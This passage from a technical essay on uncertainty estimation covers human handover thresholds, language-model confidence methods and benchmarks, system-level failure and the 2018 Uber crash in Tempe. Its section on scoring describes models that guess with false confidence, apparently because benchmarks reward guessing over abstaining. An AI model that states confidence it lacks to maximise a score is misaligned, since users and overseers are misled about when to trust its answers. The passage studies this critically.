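The threshold falls to 85% if the person is wrong 5% of the time, and to 70% if the person is wrong 20% of the time. In the example with three groups, the model gets 70% of group C right, so handing that group over is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less than 20% of the time.

The error rate of the whole arrangement is

coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × e

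where coverage again means the share of cases answered. If the model keeps groups A and B, this is 2% + 20% × e. A perfect person brings the errors down from 8% to 2%. A person who is wrong about 30% of group C brings the total back to 8%, so the handovers add cost without preventing any errors on balance.

The relevant e is the person's error rate on the cases the model hands over, which may be much higher than their average. Suppose someone is wrong on 1% of the cases in groups A and B but 20% of those in group C, because blurred boxes are hard for people too. An engineer who used the person's average of 4.8% would expect handing over group C to cost about 300, but it would actually cost 600, the same as accepting the model's answers.

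People can do better than the model on such cases if they have information it lacks. Henning gives the example of a factory camera fixed at an angle from which dust and impurities look the same. More labels won't help the model, but a worker can turn the part and look again. A remote operator who sees only the car's blurred image doesn't have any extra information.

The model's answer can also influence the reviewer. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, a paper on software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, warns of automation bias, in which clinicians accept incorrect suggestions instead of judging for themselves. If a reviewer working alone would be wrong about 5% of group C, but accepts the model's answer half the time, the error rate rises to 17.5%. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has decided would avoid this, but it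 would also hide correct answers.

Workload makes the problem worse when the data shifts. Fog may push many more boxes below the threshold, so the person gets more cases just when each one is harder. Fixing the coverage keeps the number of handovers steady, but the car then accepts answers it would normally refuse.

If e differs from case to case, the cases with the lowest model confidence are not necessarily the best ones to hand over. A box should stay with the model if the model is 60% confident and a person would be right half the time, but it should go to the person if the model is 85% confident and the person would almost certainly be right. This requires estimating the person's reliability for each case, and that estimate needs the same testing as the network's confidence.

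## Confidence in the answers of language models

A large language model answers in free text, but its predictive distribution covers only the next token, a piece of text that is often three or four characters long. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. To decide whether to accept the answer or hand it over, an engineer needs a confidence for the whole answer. The engineer can calculate one from the token probabilities, compare several answers to the same question, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or train the model to predict whether it will be right.

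### Token probabilities

The probability of an answer that consists of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is the product

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, it works much like a classifier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4's probabilities for the letters A to D. These probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

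Confidence is harder to estimate for free text because many wordings share one meaning. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 40%, "It's Paris" with 35%, "France's capital is Paris" with 20% and "Lyon" with 5%. The most probable wording has only 40%, although 95% of the probability is on the right city. The entropy is 1.74 bits over the wordings but 0.29 bits over the cities.

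An answer's total probability also falls as the answer gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 90% each has a total probability of only 12%. A common correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which brings the figure back to 90%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but say it has little theoretical justification despite some practical success.

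A deployed language model is a single set of weights, and running an ensemble of such models usually takes too much computation. Most methods instead sample several answers from one model, changing only the random seed. These samples all come from one predictive distribution, so the differences between them can't separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the model itself. Ten samples may all differ and still be correct, as when the model is asked to name any French city. They may also agree on a wrong answer if the training data contained a common misconception.

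### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, is the entropy over meanings instead of wordings. It takes three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. A second language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If they do, they belong in the same group. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group.
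3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals. If the token probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in each group.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. Here are ten invented answers:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
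|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12C", "The G12C mutant of KRAS", "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C", "KRAS with the G12C mutation", "Its target is KRAS G12C" | 0.6 |
| KRAS G12D | "KRAS G12D", "It targets KRAS G12D", "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12D" | 0.3 |
| EGFR | "EGFR" | 0.1 |

Grouping the ten answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 1.30 bits. All ten wordings differ, so counting each as a separate answer gives 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten had meant KRAS G12C, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 3.32 bits. Neither entropy is a probability of error, so an engineer still needs labelled questions to choose a threshold.

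Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models of the time, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. It had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true.

The result depends on how the second model groups the answers. When asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, the first model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user needs.

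Longer texts contain many claims, and two samples may differ because they cover different topics. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

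### Asking the model for a number

Asking a model to state its confidence along with its answer requires the least computation. It takes one call and works with models whose developers don't release token probabilities. However, the model generates the stated confidence as text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the answer.

A newer model's stated confidence can predict whether its answer is correct better than sampling does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on the same 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for the share of three further samples that matched the answer.

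The test was small, with eight wrong answers from one model and nine from the other. It also used a weak version of sampling, since three samples can produce only four different scores and the researchers matched answers by wording instead of grouping them by meaning. Still, it suggests that the 2024 ranking of methods no longer holds for every model.

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and varied how they asked for confidence in it, for instance by asking for the probability that it was wrong. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for between 4% and 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 80%. An engineer who sets a threshold with one prompt therefore shouldn't reuse it with another.

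ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter are about moving objects, a quarter need precise arithmetic and a quarter ask for a specific word in a well-known text. The rest ask for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100%.

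Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a useful baseline is the score from stating the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.143, so its varying confidence improved the score by 0.04. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The tester's confidence therefore contained much more information than the model's about which answers were right,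 although one person is weak evidence about people in general.

### Forecasts for research problems

A model's stated confidence can be far too high on harder tasks and still rank those tasks usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. They asked for problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September 2026, using web search and parallel copies of itself. A computer checked the resulting proofs.

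Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model solved nine of the other 87, a success rate of 0.103, while its mean stated probability was 0.617.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
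| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. A mathematician who worked only on the 17 problems with a stated confidence of at least 75% would have found four of the nine solutions.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the list was made. Estimates of difficulty contain errors, so picking problems with high estimates favors those whose estimates are too high. The AUROC is also uncertain, because it rests on nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems. Neither point comes close to explaining the sixfold gap between forecast and result. Khaitan and colleagues found that many high forecasts relied on a plausible reduction to a simpler problem, which the model then couldn't solve.

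### Confidence after a search through documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can run searches and programs before answering. Sánchez wrote artificial financial documents and 41 questions that each needed facts from several places. The leading model from each of six companies answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection. Each answer included a confidence from 0 to 100.

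The table covers the answers with a stated confidence of at least 90, for two of the models.

| Model and documents | Answers at 90 or more | Mean stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full collection | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full collection | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

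Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the high end of the confidence scale when it was given only the relevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was nearly the same for all its answers, so no useful threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

With the full collection, 72% of all wrong answers from the six models had a confidence of at least 80. However, Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and under a provisional revised grading the share was about 50%. The protocol gave no credit for abstaining, and no model abstained.

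### Training a model to predict its own correctness

If a language model's stated confidence is unreliable, an engineer can train a better estimator. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions with known answers to predict whether it would answer correctly. Farquhar and colleagues later tested a simpler version, which trains a small classifier on the language model's internal features without changing the model itself. The classifier did well on questions like those in its training set but worse on questions from a different dataset.

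Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such training teaches. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct option, and trained the model to predict that probability before answering. They then tested the models on topics left out of the training.

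The models' confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability before training and 0.73 after. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the untrained models wrote their confidence as text, while the trained ones produced it through an added output.

The trained models could reach that 0.73 by learning either of two things. One is accuracy, the probability on the correct option. The other is consistency, which is how concentrated the probabilities are on any one option:

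consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

Here H is the entropy over the M options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. On most questions accuracy and consistency rise and fall together, because a fairly competent model that strongly favours one option is usually right. They differ most when the model strongly favours a wrong option, as in this example.

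On medical questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero, and it never fell below 25%, the level of chance. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered new subjects such as ophthalmology. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and scientific ones. Likewise, the further an individual question was from the training questions, the closer the confidence was to consistency.

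A plausible explanation is that a model learns during training where it tends to fail, but only on the topics that the training covered. On other topics, the model can use only how concentrated its probability is on one answer, and that concentration can be the same whether the answer is true or false.

A company could still benefit from this kind of training if it has thousands of labelled questions like the ones its customers ask, but it shouldn't expect the improvement to extend to a new product or field of medicine. The experiment covered only small models that answered without working through the problem first. Larger models that reason at length may learn something more general.

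### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero if all ten samples make the same mistake, just as the members of an ensemble don't disagree about an error they all make. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

How often a language model repeats a wrong answer when sampled again depends on the model and the questions. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

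Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this with many more samples. The 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each of their questions from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of these high-agreement cases, only slightly more than the 48% for all cases.

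Changing the prompt didn't expose most of these errors. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement among the samples, though at most 30% of them were right. In this test, nobody told GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to reason step by step. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better with that instruction. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority was wrong 28% of the time.

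Samples from one model all come from the same weights, so they are even less independent than the separately trained networks of an ensemble. Checking whether a repeated answer is true requires information from outside the model, such as a document or a calculation.

### Answering instead of abstaining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

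In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79% at its maximum setting, and the highest net score (correct answers minus wrong ones), 67. These rounded figures imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and 9% were partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, was therefore roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

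Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% sounds worse than it is. Ignoring partial answers, the model answered about 91% of the questions and was wrong on 13% of those. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

Language models differ widely in how often they answer questions that have no correct answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbes and explicitly allowed "NA" as a response. The models gave an answer anyway in 33.6% of responses, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

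### Does scoring teach overconfidence?

For a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to pretraining and partly to the way developers score finished models.

The argument about pretraining extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training data. But pretraining rewards it for producing text with the same statistics as that data, which includes many statements of birthdays. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the data is a good estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

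This holds for models whose text probabilities match the data in a loose sense, which is a weaker condition than calibrated confidence in answers. It doesn't make such errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer the questions covered by a database and output "I don't know" for everything else.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. The same holds for any chance above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

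"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring discourages a known remedy for hallucination, which is to generate two answers and abstain if the model judges them inconsistent. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four models from late 2025 or earlier. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

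| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining errors were mostly mistakes the model made twice. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the prompt stated the scoring, including a reward for abstaining, the remedy improved every model's score.

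The experiment also produced direct evidence of overconfidence. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the prompt stated a deduction of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that accuracy scoring caused this overconfidence, because nobody trained the same model under two scoring systems and compared the results. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, which is a plausible but indirect link. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains false confidence. On a test scored by accuracy, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining, but it gains nothing by claiming to be 90% sure.

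Kalai and colleagues concede that a test that states a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use, because users rarely state one when they ask a question. They also concede that grading every response as correct, wrong or an abstention leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1998".

The large differences between companies suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation. All of them face much the same accuracy benchmarks, yet Gemini 4 rarely gives a wrong answer where it could abstain. But AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers, so developers who care about that ranking now have a reason to train for abstention. If that is why Gemini 4 gives so few wrong answers in these cases, it supports the argument about incentives.

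## Why confidence in one component is not confidence in the system

A detector can have well-calibrated confidence while the car that relies on it crashes for some other reason. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An uncertainty estimate concerns one component's output, given the inputs that reached that component and the model it uses.
2. A system failure can start in another component, at the interface between two components, in the timing of an action, or in a combination of outputs that would each be harmless alone.
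3. A failure that starts elsewhere need not leave any trace in the component's inputs.

If a system can fail while one of its components is correct, a threshold on that component's uncertainty estimate will miss some failures, even if the estimate improves. Suppose a car crashes 100 times in simulation. The detector made a mistake in 40 of the crashes, and in 30 of those its confidence was low enough for a threshold to flag them. A perfect uncertainty estimate for the detector would raise this to 40. In the other 60 crashes the detector was right, so its confidence should have been high.

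We can't tell from this argument how many failures a threshold will miss, because that depends on where the failures start. If nearly all of a system's failures start in its detector, the detector's confidence may be a good enough warning. This differs between systems, so someone has to check each one.

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that engineers should assess the competence of the whole robot. Machine-learning researchers usually measure how much accuracy a model loses on a set of unfamiliar, unrelated inputs. But a robot uses its model in a loop, where each action affects what the camera sees next, and the model is only one part of the software. Sinha and colleagues add that a model's uncertainty can refer to a result that matters for the task, such as how well a delivery drone lands, instead of to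 the model's accuracy.

### Twenty parts at 98%

Even if every component's estimate is correct, the estimates don't determine how often the system will work. Suppose a system has twenty parts, works only if all of them work, and has a calibrated confidence of 98% in each. Over 1,000 trips, each part fails on 20. The number of failed trips depends on how those failures overlap:

| How the failures overlap | Failed trips | System success rate |
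|---|---|---|
| All parts fail on the same 20 trips | 20 | 98% |
| The parts fail independently | about 332 | 67% |
| No two parts fail on the same trip | 400 | 60% |

In general, for parts with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

If a system needs all fifty of its parts to work, and each part has a 98% chance of working, the chance that the whole system works can be anywhere from 0 to 98%. It depends on how the failures overlap, which can't be determined from the separate confidences. To guarantee 98% for a twenty-part system however the failures overlap, engineers would need 99.9% for each part.

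Overlapping failures help here because they spoil fewer trips than separate failures would, but they hurt in a voting system, such as one built from the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested. Whether correlated errors are good or bad therefore depends on how the system combines its parts.

### Steps that depend on each other

For an agent, the parts are the steps of its trajectory, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂:

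P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed 90% and 80% of the time, multiplying gives a 72% chance that both succeed. With ρ = 0.5, the true chance is 78%.

Their first proposition is that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole trajectory. The proof uses a single flip of a fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the agent succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is still perfectly calibrated, and the product is still 25%, but the agent never succeeds.

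This result depends on the proof's definition of a successful step as one that achieves its own local goal. One could instead count a step as successful only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. Under that definition, when the coin lands heads in the second case, the first step fails too, because the agent can no longer complete the task. A confidence of 50% in the first step is then wrong, and the counterexample no longer works. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is running, and estimating it means estimating whether the whole task will succeed, which is the original problem.

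The proposition also assumes that the agent can't recover from a failed step. Many agents retry a failed search or revise a bad plan, so the task can still succeed after a step fails.

For longer trajectories, there is a kind of multiplication that is always correct:

P(all succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

where qₖ is the probability that step k succeeds if every earlier step has succeeded. The usual step accuracy pₖ also counts runs in which something has already gone wrong. The second proposition of Lin and colleagues gives the difference:

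qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that all steps before step k succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and success at all earlier steps. The error from multiplying ordinary accuracies is at most the sum of the absolute values of these differences.

If twenty steps each succeed 98% of the time and ρₖ is 0.1 throughout, the chance that all twenty succeed is 74%, compared with 67% under independence. The difference between q and p grows from 0.2 percentage points at the second step to 0.8 at the twentieth, because runs with no earlier failure become rarer. The bound becomes less useful as trajectories get longer. In a 20-step example from the paper, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, so it no longer rules anything out.

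There is little evidence yet on how strong this dependence is in practice. In ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks, Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation for both models they tested, and multiplying step accuracies gave too low a figure for all but the shortest runs. In chains of questions, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Positive correlation makes the product too low, so if the product of an agent's confidences is far too high, the individual confidences are probably too high.

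### Parts that work in a system that fails

This arithmetic assumes that the system succeeds exactly when all of its parts do. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, has long argued against that assumption. Leveson (2004) accepted that models of accidents as chains of events work well for failures of physical components and relatively simple systems, but argued that newer systems were stretching the limits of these models. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* states, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

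One of the book's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he could only assume they were shut. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let the water run to one side. The ship was also moving fast in shallow water. The people who planned the ship, harbour, cargo and timetable had made reasonable decisions given the information they had, but they didn't know how those decisions would combine.

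Somebody failed to close the ferry's doors, so this is not a pure case of a system failing while every part works. But a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open a few years earlier and arrived safely, so whether that mistake is fatal depends on the conditions.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software doesn't wear out or break as a valve does, and that it contributes to accidents mostly by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. In the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, features that the designers had deliberately built into the control software made the reaction harder for the operators to control. Leveson concludes that engineers should treat safety as a problem of controlling the whole system's behaviour, of which controlling component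 failure is only one part.

The self-driving car could fail in this way through timing alone. Suppose the specifications allow the detector 0.2 seconds to report an object, the tracker another 0.3 seconds to confirm it, and the planner 0.5 seconds between plans. All three can meet their specifications while the car takes a full second to react. At 45 miles per hour, it travels 20 metres in that time.

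With twenty parts that each meet their specification 98% of the time, the system's success rate could therefore be below 60% or above 98%. Those bounds would hold with the right specifications, but only because "right" then means that the system works whenever its parts meet them. That definition doesn't help with an uncertainty estimate, because a detector learns its confidence from labels such as "pedestrian" and "lamp post", which contain no information about whether its specification suits the rest of the car.

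### Alarms about things that don't matter

A component can also be rightly uncertain about something that has no effect on the task. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with a black ceiling. Its camera images are out-of-distribution, but the colour of the ceiling, unlike an unfamiliar obstacle on the floor, doesn't affect where the robot can drive.

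McAllister and colleagues trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and rebuild an image from them. Because this network was trained only on familiar images, the images it rebuilds look familiar too. For each new image, the method rebuilds several versions and passes them to a second network, which predicts when the robot will hit something. If the versions differ only in ceiling colour, the predictions are similar and the uncertainty is low. If the first network rebuilds a strange obstacle differently each time, the predictions vary and the uncertainty is higher.

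They trained the networks on recordings of a small remote-controlled car in one building and tested them on recordings from another. In the test, the car could ask a person for help, and the researchers assumed that help always prevented a crash. The table gives the share of crashes avoided when the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Basis for asking for help | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
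| Novelty of the image | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| One network's collision prediction | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Novelty and collision prediction together | 81.3% | 62.0% | 7.6% |
| Ensemble's collision predictions | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with rebuilt images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

The novelty score did worse than chance. Using it prevented less than a quarter of the car's crashes, while asking for help at random half the time would have prevented about half. Adding the score to the collision prediction also made the results worse. Rebuilding the images helped the ensemble only a little and made it slightly worse at 90%, though it improved some of the other networks' results by up to seven percentage points. Most of the benefit came from predicting collisions, which is what the task requires, rather than measuring how strange the image was.

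### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

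| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
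| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design made the changing labels much more harmful than they had to be. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever an object's label changed, the software predicted its path without using its earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and a bicycle in a traffic lane as travelling along that lane. The sensors had located her several times as she walked towards the car's lane, but the software stopped using those positions each time her label changed.

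At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if that could still prevent the crash, which it couldn't. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

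The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled it during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

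The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

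The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. KQED quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that "all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally". The labels were wrong, so at least one component gave the wrong output. But the delay, the braking limit and the loss of tracking history all followed Uber's design.

### Which estimate would have warned, and when

The NTSB's figures imply that the car had to start full braking about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. Uber's software braked less hard than the car could, so it would have needed to start slightly earlier.

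Confidence that an object was ahead would not have helped, because the sensors had detected one from 5.6 seconds before impact and the software had registered it. A collision-risk estimate based on the predicted paths would have risen only 1.5 or 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late.

Uncertainty about the predicted path would probably have been high much earlier, since the prediction kept switching between "stationary" and "along the next lane". But neither path led into the car's lane, so a planner that allowed for both would still have had no reason to brake. The true path was not among the options because the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) call this ontological uncertainty, meaning that a model leaves out a relevant part of the world. They argue that components with uncertainty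 estimates can hardly cope with it, and that engineers do better to look for such gaps by observing the system in use. Uber could have done this, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed this way.

Confidence in the object's label is the best candidate for a warning. The label changed between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact and then several more times, so a good estimate of confidence may well have been low at least 2 seconds before impact. However, the NTSB's reports give no confidence values, and a classifier can switch labels while assigning high confidence to each one. The car would also have needed a way to respond to the warning. If labels often change on ordinary drives, braking at every change would cause frequent unnecessary stops, and false alarms of this kind were the reason for the one-second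 delay.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. The newer software kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere, among other changes, so the test can't isolate the effect of each one. Although Uber ran the simulation itself, the result suggests that it could have prevented the crash by changing design rules, without any better measure of uncertainty.

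### Upstream trouble may show in the inputs

One objection is that a component's uncertainty estimate can also reflect errors elsewhere in the system. If the tracker merges a pedestrian with a cyclist, the resulting track may jump sideways in a way no person moves. A path predictor that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs could then assign high uncertainty to its prediction.

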